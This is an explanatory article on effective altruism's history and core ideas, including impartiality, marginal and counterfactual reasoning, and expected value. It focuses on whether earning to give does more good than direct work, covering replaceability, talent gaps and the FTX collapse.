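# Effective altruism's core ideas: earning to give, expected value and tractability

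## What do effective altruists believe?

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a social movement. Its supporters use evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good for a given amount of money or time, then try to act on the answer. They think the choice of a charity or career matters far more than people usually think, because some ways of helping plausibly achieve a hundred times as much as others with the same resources. They have put money and work into malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

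### Where the movement came from

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", published in 1972 during a famine in Bangladesh. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He says he ought to wade in and save the child, even though his clothes will get muddy. He argues from this case that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so. People in rich countries can prevent deaths abroad with money they would otherwise spend on things of little importance. Singer concludes that they have a duty to give this money, though most people thought of such giving as generous but optional.

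Unlike the child in the pond, the famine's victims are far away, and millions of other people could help them. Singer argued that neither difference matters, because a distant child is no less badly off and one bystander's inaction does not excuse another's. In a passage quoted in *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), he wrote that the principle looks uncontroversial, but that if people acted on it "our lives, our society, and our world would be fundamentally changed".

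The argument left open where the money should go. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs and, with $300,000 from former coworkers, started GiveWell, which studies charities to find those that help people most per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income for life. Singer, Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, all signed the pledge in November 2009. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The two Oxford groups then wanted a common organisation, and on 3 December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill (2019) recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that the movement got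 its name from this vote.

Effective altruism also attracted large donors. GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

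The movement has no leader and no membership roll, so any figure for its size is a proxy. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* lists 11,028 people in 118 countries who have taken the lifetime pledge, up from about 300 at the start of 2013 and just over 7,000 in 2022 (University of Oxford, 2022). Roughly 1,100 people signed in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy*. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that the movement was "on an up" after the hard years that followed Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the same interview, published as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he acknowledged that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but said global health has received much more money for many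 years. That balance could shift as people who earned fortunes at AI companies start to give.

### A project or a duty?

For several years, supporters defined effective altruism in their own ways. Karnofsky described it as trying to do as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour. Singer made it a moral claim that we should do the most good we can. MacAskill's 2019 definition has two parts. The first is research that uses evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources. He tentatively takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, counted impartially. The second is practice, which means using the findings to try to improve the world.

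Under this definition, effective altruism is about doing as much good as possible with the resources people have set aside for that purpose. The definition doesn't specify how much they should set aside, so someone who gives away 1 per cent of her income with great care fits it, while someone who gives away half without thought does not. It also uses "evidence" in a broad sense. Critics sometimes suppose that effective altruists trust only randomised trials, and MacAskill replies that no trial could measure, say, the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

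Effective altruists' idea of impartiality can be defined precisely. Two possible worlds that contain the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be paired with the people in the other so that both members of every pair have the same wellbeing. A world in which Ana thrives and Ben suffers is therefore as good as one in which they swap places, whatever their nationalities. This condition is weaker than utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of wellbeing. Egalitarians can accept it, as can people who give extra weight to the worst off, but people who think compatriots count for more cannot. The restriction to wellbeing also excludes art and biodiversity as ends in themselves, though MacAskill calls this a working assumption and would revise it if the community came to think that promoting other goods was the best way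 to improve the world.

The most contested choice in defining effective altruism was to leave out duty. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent did not want the definition to require any sacrifice, and 12.5 per cent did. MacAskill's reason for leaving duty out is partly strategic. He wants to design a concept that people with many moral views can use, and almost any moral view leaves room for asking how to help more with the same money. But in a 2017 survey of members, 56.5 per cent of 1,843 respondents saw effective altruism as an obligation or moral duty, and 37.7 per cent saw it as an opportunity. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures are only suggestive.

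MacAskill is one of those who believe in a duty, and he argues for it separately, in two steps, in an essay titled *Effective Altruism*. The first step is that most middle-class and richer people in rich countries must make helping others a significant part of their lives, for instance by giving a tenth of their income or volunteering ten hours a week. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all recognise some duty to help. The good at stake is very large, since GiveWell estimated at the time that bednets could save a life for about $3,500. The sacrifice is small, since in the United States a 10 per cent lower income goes with only about a 1 per cent drop in life satisfaction.

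His second step is that people must use those resources, within the limits of others' rights, in whatever way does the most good. If the harms that others suffer are urgent enough to justify giving, they are also a reason to give in the way that prevents the most harm. The differences can be large. MacAskill puts the cost of a year of healthy life at about $100 through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and at about $40,000 through extra spending by Britain's National Health Service, 400 times as much. People surveyed guessed that the best charities were about one and a half times as good as typical ones.

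The philosopher Brian Berkey doubts that effective altruism can leave duty out of its definition. In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, he starts from what effective altruists do and whom they criticise, and finds three commitments: that people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to act, that everyone's interests matter equally wherever they live, and that evidence should guide the choice among ways of helping. He adds an unconditional obligation to help, because without one effective altruists would have no ground for criticising people who spend everything on luxuries or people who give to the local opera house.

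Some philosophers have proposed a weaker duty. Theron Pummer argues that a person may give nothing, but that if she gives, she must not choose a much worse option when the better one requires no greater sacrifice. Berkey objects that this excuses the opera lover, for whom giving up the opera is a sacrifice. He seems right that the movement's practice presupposes a duty, but that doesn't settle whether the definition of effective altruism should include one. MacAskill has a fair point that a person can do the research and act on it without deciding whether there is such a duty.

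### Do people owe more to their own?

Every version so far gives strangers the same weight as people close to us, which most people do not. Most people think a mother does wrong if she lets her own child go hungry so that two strangers' children can eat, and many would say something similar about neighbours and fellow citizens. Levov recalls hearing the pond story as a young farm worker and wondering why he should give money to someone "with whom I have no connection".

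In September 2026 this old objection became a political slogan. Several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, the Trump administration wanted it faster, and officials blamed effective altruism for the alarm. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy more widely. A memo by an outside political adviser to the president then circulated in the White House. In the copy obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*), the adviser accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

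The first charge is half right. Impartiality requires giving everyone equal weight, not preferring foreigners, but a dollar buys much more health in a poor country, so a donor who weighs everyone equally will in practice send most of her money abroad. The charge about shrimp is weaker. Neither MacAskill nor Berkey says effective altruists must count an animal's interests as heavily as a person's, although Berkey thinks the commitments he does require are hard to square with indifference to factory farming. The slogan comes from a government department, whose officials spend other people's money and may well owe those people priority. It doesn't follow that a private donor owes them priority when she spends her own.

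Singer replied in October with an essay in his newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He retold the pond story and pointed out that donors who follow evaluators such as GiveWell have sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks strangers have no claim on our help. But the critics care about how that claim compares with a daughter's or a fellow citizen's, and Singer says little about that in the essay.

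Effective altruists can better answer the objection from family by claiming less. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* applies impartiality only to "the resources we choose to devote to altruism". MacAskill's duty takes up a significant part of a life, not all of it. Berkey allows well-off people to spend a substantial portion of what they have on family and friends, and accepts that they may have special obligations to their children. The objection is much weaker if a parent can put her child first with nine tenths of her income and be impartial with the last tenth.

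It keeps some force against the remaining tenth. A donor might accept a duty to give and still want the gift to stay in her own country, though Berkey says such a person is not an effective altruist. The argument against her has to rest on the numbers. On MacAskill's figures, she would have to value a year of health for a British patient more than 400 times as much as a year for someone at risk of malaria. Few people who believe in special obligations think they are that strong. If the ratio were three, many would think them strong enough, and the case for sending the money abroad would depend much more heavily on strict impartiality.

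### Comparing ways to help

Effective altruists borrow much of their method from economics. For example, they tend to think at the margin, asking what the next dollar or hour would achieve rather than what past spending and work achieved on average. Suppose a charity has vaccinated 100,000 children at $2 each, but the children it has not reached live in remote villages where each vaccination costs $50. A second charity vaccinates children at $10 each and could go on doing so. The first charity has spent less per child so far, but the next $1,000 would vaccinate 20 children there and 100 at the second.

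Average and marginal returns differ in this way mainly because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. A village's first well may save hours of walking a day, while its fifth hardly shortens anyone's trip. A donation to a famous, well-funded problem may therefore achieve little.

Effective altruists also consider what would have happened anyway. An act's counterfactual impact is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that the average new pledger will donate roughly $100,000 over a lifetime, but after adjustments the organisation credits its own work with only about $15,000 of effective giving per pledge. Claiming the full $100,000 would mean assuming, among other things, that none of these people would have given anything without the pledge.

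Cause neutrality means choosing a problem by how much good one can do there, not by personal attachment. Of effective altruists' habits, it departs furthest from ordinary charity. MacAskill imagines a volunteer doctor on her last day in a poor country's hospital, who can either operate on an elderly man with prostate cancer or cure two children of malaria. He thinks that even if her father had died of prostate cancer, that would clearly not be reason enough to let the children die, and that a donor choosing between causes faces the same choice with more lives at stake. He adds that personal attachment is an arbitrary guide, since a death from prostate cancer might just as well lead someone to support research on all cancers, or to help only British patients.

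The hospital case is persuasive about diseases but less so about people, since a doctor whose father was the patient might be forgiven for operating on him. The point about arbitrary lines is also weaker than it looks, because friendships and neighbourhoods have vague boundaries too, and people still owe things to friends and neighbours.

Effective altruists are neutral between causes in principle, but they do not all support the same one. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave 42 per cent of its money to global health and development, 15 per cent to risks from advanced AI and 10 per cent to farm animal welfare. Effective altruists say they are equally open-minded about methods, including political campaigns, but the most common criticism of them is that they neglect politics.

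Effective altruists have to decide whether to give their working hours or their money. One way to give money is earning to give, which means taking a higher-paid job than they otherwise would and donating much of the extra income. To compare a modest result that is nearly certain with a large one that probably won't happen, they use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's example, a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of ten lives, so it is better than saving five for sure.

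Effective altruists choose which problem to focus on by considering its importance (how much good solving the whole problem would do), neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and tractability (the share of it that a given proportional increase in resources would solve). This choice and the choice between donating and working directly on a problem affect each other. If the most promising problem has plenty of money but too few skilled researchers, for example, someone who chooses it may do more good by working on it than by donating.

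## Why might giving money do more good than giving time?

80,000 Hours, the group that made earning to give famous, uses the term in *Earning to give* for people who take a higher-paid job in order to donate, but only if they believe the job is morally neutral or positive. They must also donate a large part of the extra earnings, typically 20 to 50 per cent of their whole salary, to organisations they think are highly effective. A banker who gives 2 per cent of his bonus to his old university doesn't qualify. Many of those who qualify have ordinary professional jobs, though some start companies or work in finance.

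The idea is older than effective altruism. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached in the eighteenth century that people should "gain all you can, save all you can, give all you can", provided they didn't hurt themselves or their neighbours to gain it. A century later, Friedrich Engels helped manage a textile business to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. Engels fits the definition less well than a Methodist who followed Wesley's advice, because he thought the economic system that paid him was unjust.

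80,000 Hours illustrates the case for giving money with a corporate lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and volunteers at a charity, doing work that others would do for the minimum wage. If she spent that hour practicing law and donated her fee, the charity could hire 100 people for an hour. Effective altruists ask whether the same reasoning applies to a whole career.

### Four arguments for giving money

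MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argued that giving money usually does more good than giving time. He set aside what people are obliged to do and asked only which career does more for others. His example is Sophie, a graduate who can work as a charity doctor in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 on average and donate two thirds of it. She lives on $50,000 either way.

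MacAskill begins with the pay gap, which he calls the financial discrepancy. Sophie's $100,000 would pay for a doctor to replace her at the charity and for a second doctor, so she would do twice as much good by donating. This holds only if the charity can find doctors about as good as Sophie for $50,000 each, and the calculation leaves out tax and the cost of equipping and supervising the extra doctor. Someone who moves from a charity to a similar job in a company may also gain little. Morduch and Szafarz (2019), in *Altruism and Occupational Choice*, cite official figures that put average pay in American nonprofits at 97 per cent of pay in for-profit firms. Sophie gains a lot because she would change occupation, for instance from medicine in a poor country to finance.

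MacAskill's second point is that money is fungible, so a donor can support almost any cause, while a charity worker can help only through the organisation that hires her. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries produce 60 times as much benefit per dollar as the median one. If that is right, giving half a salary to one of the best would do 30 times as much good as spending a full salary on the median one. But the gap matters only to someone who couldn't get a job at one of the best programmes herself. The donor also has to choose well, and the programme has to be able to use more money.

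Giving money also helps when people are uncertain which cause is best. Over a 30-year career, Sophie should expect new evidence and new moral arguments to change her mind. A donor can then redirect her gifts within a day, while a specialist in poverty relief would struggle to move into green technology. The advantage is smaller for people whose skills are useful in many causes. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a good manager at a biosecurity charity who could probably also run an organisation that works on climate change.

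MacAskill's paper takes its title from the replaceability argument. A worker is replaceable to the degree that someone else would do a similar job about as well in their place. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, someone else would take it and might save nine. Her counterfactual impact would then be one life a week. Someone else would also take the lucrative job if she turned it down, but that person would almost certainly not donate two thirds of the salary.

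These considerations multiply. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity job would have happened without her. On these guesses, donating does 40 times as much good as taking the charity job (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

He calls these figures conservative, but most of the factor of 40 comes from the guess about charities. If Sophie can get a job at one of the better ones, the factor drops to four. He also discounts her work, but not her donations, for what would have happened anyway. If the two people she funds would otherwise have done half as much good in other jobs, the factor falls from four to two, and an unusually good doctor could easily make up that difference. MacAskill accepts that not everyone should follow his advice, since charities would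 still need workers. His conclusion also depends on rich people keeping most of their wealth.

### Jeff Kaufman's two careers

80,000 Hours illustrates the idea with Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google. He and his wife, Julia Wise, publicly pledged to give away 30 per cent of their income and usually aimed for half. In the organisation's example, he earns $250,000, donates $125,000 and lives on the rest, while the head of a small charity earns $65,000. His donation would cover almost two such salaries, and he would still have nearly twice as much to live on as the charity head. By December 2022 the couple had given about $2 million over 13 years, roughly half of it to charities that GiveWell recommended. Using a cautious estimate of $5,000 to save a life, Kaufman calculated that this half had saved about 200 lives.

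80,000 Hours warns that comparing salaries can't show that Kaufman did more good at Google than he would have at a charity. Paying for two more charity heads is valuable only if two capable people are waiting for funding.

On his last day at Google, Kaufman (2022) explained in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* that he had rejoined the company in 2017 in order to donate. Even then he thought earning to give was probably not the best he could do, but he had found nothing else that suited him. By 2022, he wrote, effective altruist organisations had much more funding, so his donations mattered less. He had also grown more confident that people could tell whether work against catastrophic risks was succeeding, and he had found a job in Boston that used his skills, at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material from sewage in the hope of catching new pandemics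 early. The couple still donate a significant fraction of their income, but they now expect to do most of their good through their work.

His skills and earning power had probably changed little in those five years, but the amount other donors were offering had changed, and so had the availability of a suitable job.

### How much would someone else have done?

The replaceability argument can make a charity job seem almost pointless. Suppose a worker would produce 100 units of good in a post and the next candidate would produce 90. By taking the job, she adds 10. If she instead takes a high-paying job and funds a new post at the charity, someone about as able as the next candidate fills it and produces 90, so giving looks nine times as good.

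This sum leaves out what the other candidates would do elsewhere. Suppose each of them would produce 30 units in another job. If the worker takes the charity post, the runner-up produces those 30 units elsewhere, so she adds 10 + 30 = 40. If she pays for a new post, the person who fills it gives up 30 units of other work, so she adds 90 − 30 = 60. Giving still does more good, but only by a ratio of three to two. If the candidates would produce 40 units elsewhere, the two choices are equal, and above 40 taking the job does more good. A runner-up at one effective charity may well go to another, so the figure could easily be that high.

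Donations can be replaceable too. In *Replaceability in altruism*, Kuhn pointed out that a transparent charity with capable staff and good evidence will probably find funding from someone. A donor who fills such a charity's budget may mostly free other donors' money for other uses, in which case the good she does depends on where that money goes.

Economists can give some idea of how complete the replacement of workers is likely to be. When one more person is willing to work in an occupation, wages fall very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave for better pay elsewhere. How many jobs this adds depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of labour demand, d, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1 per cent. The elasticity of labour supply, s, is the percentage of workers who leave when wages fall by 1 per cent.

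Suppose there are L workers and the newcomer lowers wages by a small fraction x. Employers then want d·x·L more workers. The supply of workers changes by one newcomer minus the s·x·L people who leave. The two changes must be equal, so d·x·L = 1 − s·x·L, which means that x·L = 1/(d + s). Total employment therefore increases by

d/(d + s).

The number of jobs a newcomer adds is always between zero and one. If supply and demand are equally elastic, she adds half a job. If supply is three times as elastic as demand, she adds a quarter of a job.

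80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* argues that this effect holds on average even for a single person, although no employer adjusts wages because of one applicant. If a newcomer lowers the market wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is a 50 per cent chance that this prompts some employer to hire one more person, she has added half a job in expectation. The article also gives rough figures for different kinds of work.

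| Kind of work | Jobs added by one more willing worker | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with capped entry, such as medicine | About 0 | The number of training places doesn't respond to applicants |
| Banking and consulting | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers want these jobs for their own sake and stay when pay falls |
| Very specialised posts, such as research at GiveWell | Close to 1 | Employers can't find enough suitable people |

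Medical schools come closest to MacAskill's picture. American schools had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Physician Competition* (2026), and the ratio has been above two every year since 2003. If one applicant withdraws, another takes the place, and the number of doctors hardly changes.

The figure for charities casts doubt on MacAskill's assumption that a charity worker mostly displaces someone else. A charity with a fixed payroll can hire 1 per cent more people when pay falls by 1 per cent, so its d is about 1, and a newcomer adds more than half a job whenever s is below 1. All the figures in the table are informed guesses, though. Researchers have seldom measured these elasticities for single occupations, and their results can differ widely. Estimates of nurses' supply to an individual hospital range from 0.1 to 3.8. Supply to one hospital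 isn't the same as supply to the whole profession, but with d at 1, that range would mean a newcomer adds anywhere from 0.9 to 0.2 of a job.

Kuhn noted in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms, including the trading company Jane Street, hire everyone who meets their standard, so someone who joins takes nobody's place. One commenter replied that firms raise the standard as more good people enter the industry, which brings the result closer to that of an ordinary job market. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented that an extra worker usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. He denied that his organisation had ever said that a person's direct effect in a harmful job is nil because someone else would do it.

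Todd was more self-critical in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He wrote that employers who lose their first choice often find no suitable substitute and leave the post empty, and that even when they do find one, the first choice may have been much better. He apologised to readers whom the idea had discouraged from joining effective organisations, including his own.

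Todd kept the replaceability argument for earning to give but called it relatively weak. The argument is that hardly anyone donates 30 per cent of their income, so someone else in a serious donor's job would be unlikely to give as much. He put more weight on the flexibility of donations, the good research available on where to give, the skills people gain in well-paid careers, and some people's unusual talent for making money.

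### A doctor's sum

In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, starts from an estimate that each doctor in Britain saves about 70 lives over a career, calculated by dividing the total benefit of medicine by the number of doctors. But Britain already has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people, and they do the most urgent work first. Lewis fitted a curve to data from many countries and found that one more doctor would prevent the loss of about five years of healthy life each year. Over a 40-year career, that comes to 200 healthy years, or roughly seven lives.

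Richer countries have more doctors, but their people are also healthier for other reasons. Adjusting for this halved the estimate and left the link between doctors and health statistically insignificant. Lewis then allowed for the contribution of nurses and other staff, and for the fixed number of medical school places, and ended with an estimate of one or two lives saved per career.

One doctor donated about £10,000 in his first year of practice. He counted only the half that went to global health charities, about $8,000. Assuming that $5,000 saves one life, he estimated that this money saved 1.6 lives, compared with about 0.1 from his clinical work that year.

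The large gap doesn't show that Lewis should have changed jobs. Any doctor can donate, so only the extra money from a better-paid job counts in favour of earning to give. Lewis planned to choose a lucrative speciality for that reason, then left for other work that he expects will do even more good. His result also depends on where he worked. On his curve, an extra doctor makes a large difference in countries with fewer than about 50 doctors per 100,000 people, and Sophie's charity job might well be in one of them.

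### When direct work does more

Paul Christiano, later known for his research on AI safety, found a way to compare working and giving without estimating replaceability separately. In draft notes, Christiano (2013) imagined someone who creates value V by working on a project and could earn a salary S elsewhere. If she leaves and donates the salary, she can pay other people to work on the project. Each of them creates value V′ and requires a salary S′. Her donation pays for S/S′ of them, so leaving does more good only if

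V′/S′ > V/S.

Suppose a woman working on a project produces 100 units a year, and could instead take another job and donate $150,000 a year to the project. If replacements produce 60 units each and want $100,000, her donation would pay for one and a half of them, who would produce 90 units, so she should stay. If they would do the work for $75,000, it would pay for two, who would produce 120 units, so she should leave.

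Christiano doubted that people who give money instead of working directly can hire good replacements for low pay. Some effective altruists argued that a talented young person could earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, enough to employ several researchers for life. But equally talented researchers could presumably earn that much too, so they would need a reason to work for far less. Some accept low pay because they love research, and in that case someone who would be just as happy in a bank should work there and fund them. If that isn't the reason, she has probably overestimated her earnings or underestimated how hard the research is. He added that people who care about a project work harder and more creatively in ways that no manager can check, which makes them hard to replace with money. He tentatively concluded that effective altruists undervalued direct work.

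Christiano's inequality is a test of comparative advantage. It compares how good a person is at direct work, relative to what she could earn, with the same ratio for other people. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates this with a community of 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. A Carlie can produce 3 units of direct work or earn $4 to donate, while a Dave can produce 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn, they raise $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work and produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, they raise $80, which pays for everyone else to do direct work but produces only 60 units. Carlies are better at both jobs, but the Daves should do the earning because a Dave gives up half a unit of direct work for each dollar earned, compared with three quarters of a unit for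 a Carlie.

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and his colleague Matt each considered either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They decided that Todd would be better at running it and Matt would earn more. According to Todd, in *How can we best work together as a community*, Matt became one of its largest early donors and also helped to start several other charities. If both had chosen to earn, 80,000 Hours would never have existed.

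This reasoning works best in a small group whose members know one another's plans. Someone outside such a group can start by considering her own finances. In Morduch and Szafarz's economic model, a worker with little money to spare can help a charity only by working for it at low pay, even if she cares about it deeply, while someone with more to spare can choose between working and giving. The economists also describe a "warm glow", the satisfaction of doing good oneself, which can draw people into charity jobs when their money would have helped more. They cite laboratory evidence that people prefer giving their labour to giving the same value in money. This preference may partly explain the common feeling that charity work is nobler than donating.

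Whether money or time does more good depends as much on the charity's situation as on the worker's. Effective altruists call an organisation funding-constrained if it has good candidates it can't afford, and talent-constrained if it has money but can't find the right people. Donations do more for the first kind, while someone with scarce skills and a strong fit for the job can do more by joining the second. A weak hire may add very little even when an organisation needs staff, because each new person takes up managers' time. Christiano observed that someone two thirds as productive as another worker can be worth much less than two thirds as much.

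80,000 Hours suggests asking organisations whether they would prefer a person's money or her work. Someone who could donate $30,000 a year can put this question to an organisation she admires, and also ask what annual donation would be worth as much to it as hiring her. Her question should specify whether someone else would fill the post if she turned it down. Suppose a charity values her work at $80,000 a year and the next candidate's at $60,000. If it would hire that candidate, she adds only $20,000 by joining, and her $30,000 donation is worth more. If it would leave the post empty, she adds the full $80,000. She should also ask what the next candidate would do otherwise, because if that person could do good elsewhere, the case for taking the job is stronger.

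The answers will be rough, especially early in a career, when neither side knows how good she will become or how much she could earn. Christiano pointed out that employers also have a reason to favour hiring her, because they are certain to benefit from her work but she might later give her money to someone else. He thought it more useful to ask whether the organisation's marginal hire, the person it would only just decide to take on, seems better or worse suited to the job than she is, relative to each person's other options.

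## How many people should earn to give?

Like a single charity, a field can be short of money or people. Malaria prevention is mostly funding-constrained, because charities know how to hand out bednets and more money buys more nets. A young research field is more often talent-constrained, since few people can do the work or judge who else could. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), donors who worried about pandemics could fund an existing profession of biosecurity experts, but AI safety had no such profession, so donors took longer to spend their money there.

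A rough calculation shows how the right share of earners depends on costs and on other donors. Suppose 1,000 people want to help, and each can either do direct work for a salary of $100,000 a year or earn and donate $50,000 a year. If a fraction e of them earn to give, they raise 50e million dollars a year and the others need 100(1 − e) million, so the amounts match when e is two thirds. If a billionaire adds $40 million a year, only 40 per cent need to earn to give, and if she adds $100 million, nobody does. If donations must also buy $100,000 worth of nets a year for each worker to hand out, the share with the billionaire's $40 million rises to 64 per cent.

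The answer therefore changes whenever a large donor arrives or leaves, and 80,000 Hours has changed its advice several times.

### From slogan to minority path

In its early years, 80,000 Hours led its publicity with earning to give. Its staff often explained their advice by comparing earning to give with charity work, and they didn't push back when journalists wanted to focus on it. The BBC, the Washington Post and the Daily Mail covered the idea, and many readers came to think the organisation recommended little else.

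In July 2015, 80,000 Hours published *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*. It reported a straw poll of four staff members, who estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if they were open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. One answered 10 per cent, two 15 and one 20. The staff had previously thought that a large proportion should do so.

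The article gave several reasons. Effective altruist organisations reported that they were shorter of good staff than of money. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, planned to spend most of its billions within 30 to 40 years and would need capable people to spend them well. A few successful earners could already pay several salaries each. Many altruistic people would enjoy only a high-earning career, so those willing to do any job could take roles that fewer others would fill. The article made an exception for people who think the best cause is giving cash to the very poor, who should probably want more than 10 per cent to earn to give.

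### What is a good hire worth?

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage of people by asking organisations how much money they would give up to keep a recent hire. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports a median of $307,000 from 12 answers. Later that year, it asked leaders and staff a more precise question, about losing a hire for three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports median answers of $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that a year later the medians had risen to $450,000 and $3 million, based on 26 and 27 answers respectively. Spread over three years, $450,000 is $150,000 a year, which is more than most graduates could donate in any year.

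Eighteen people in the 2017 survey also estimated how much more good their organisations would do with twice the funding or with twice as many good applicants. The median answers were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants.

These figures are weak evidence about careers. Many respondents probably answered quickly and from instinct. In 2018, a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, while another tenth said $20 million or more. A recent hire has already been through selection and training, so the next applicant is worth less. An organisation that raises money easily will also name larger sums in a survey. Few respondents worked on poverty, and the organisers left out charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, so the answers mainly concern research and movement building. 80,000 Hours itself advised readers not to change their minds much because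 of the figures.

In 2019 80,000 Hours decided that naming the specific skills in short supply was more useful than describing a general shortage of talent. Some readers had taken "talent gap" to mean that any capable person could easily get a job at an effective altruist organisation. In 2021 it estimated that its top problem areas offered about 240 supporting jobs a year, while perhaps 1,000 committed people early in their careers were looking for such work. A field can badly need experienced managers and still turn away most of its applicants. For many of those applicants, earning to give may be the best remaining option.

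More recent surveys are no larger. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had 25 respondents at a meeting of the movement's leaders, and a shorter version sent to other organisations had seven.

### The surplus and the collapse

By July 2021 the movement appeared to have far more money than it could spend. 80,000 Hours guessed that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, give or take $10 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of this, and Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX for $16.5 billion. Committed money had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, while the number of active members was growing by 10 to 20 per cent.

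The article illustrated this with invented but plausible round numbers. A fund of $50 billion can pay out 2 per cent a year, or $1 billion, without shrinking. If donors employed 30 per cent of 7,500 members at $100,000 each, they would spend $225 million a year, leaving $775 million unused. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million unused. In practice the movement was spending about $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of its total funds.

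The article called FTX's success arguably a "huge vindication" of earning to give, since Bankman-Fried had set out to make money in order to donate it. But it concluded that his fortune made other people's donations less valuable, and it urged people early in their careers to seriously consider other options first. Its author would usually rather find one more well-suited grantmaker or project leader than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often rather than one giving $10 million. He thought the funding surplus was mostly in AI safety, other work on the long-term future and movement building, and was less sure that global health had one.

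He also warned that FTX could lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash. In May 2022 MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried was worth an estimated $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). Six months later FTX was bankrupt. More than a third of the money counted in 2021 never became available to charity, and organisations that had planned on it had to find other donors.

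After the collapse, 80,000 Hours (2023) removed founding new projects from its list of priority careers, partly because less funding was available. It also became more sceptical of trying to get extremely rich in order to give, mainly because of the harm and corruption that such ambition can bring.

Global health then lost government funding. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes, and Britain and other governments announced cuts. Unlike the loss of FTX, these cuts hit a field where charities already knew how to use more money, so they strengthened the case for earning to give to poverty charities. 80,000 Hours still thinks earning to give is usually not the best path, but recommends that people consider it most seriously if they suit a well-paid job, are very unsure which problem matters most, or want to help a field that is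 short of money.

### How many do it, and how much do they give?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys effective altruists every year or two. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, though not all of them answered every question. That year, 15 per cent named earning to give as their main career strategy, up from 10.2 per cent in 2022. The 2024 figure happens to match the middle of the range 80,000 Hours gave in 2015. The share was 21.4 per cent among the least involved respondents and 9.8 per cent among the most involved. Less involved people are less likely to fill in a long survey about the movement, so the true share may be higher than 15 per cent.

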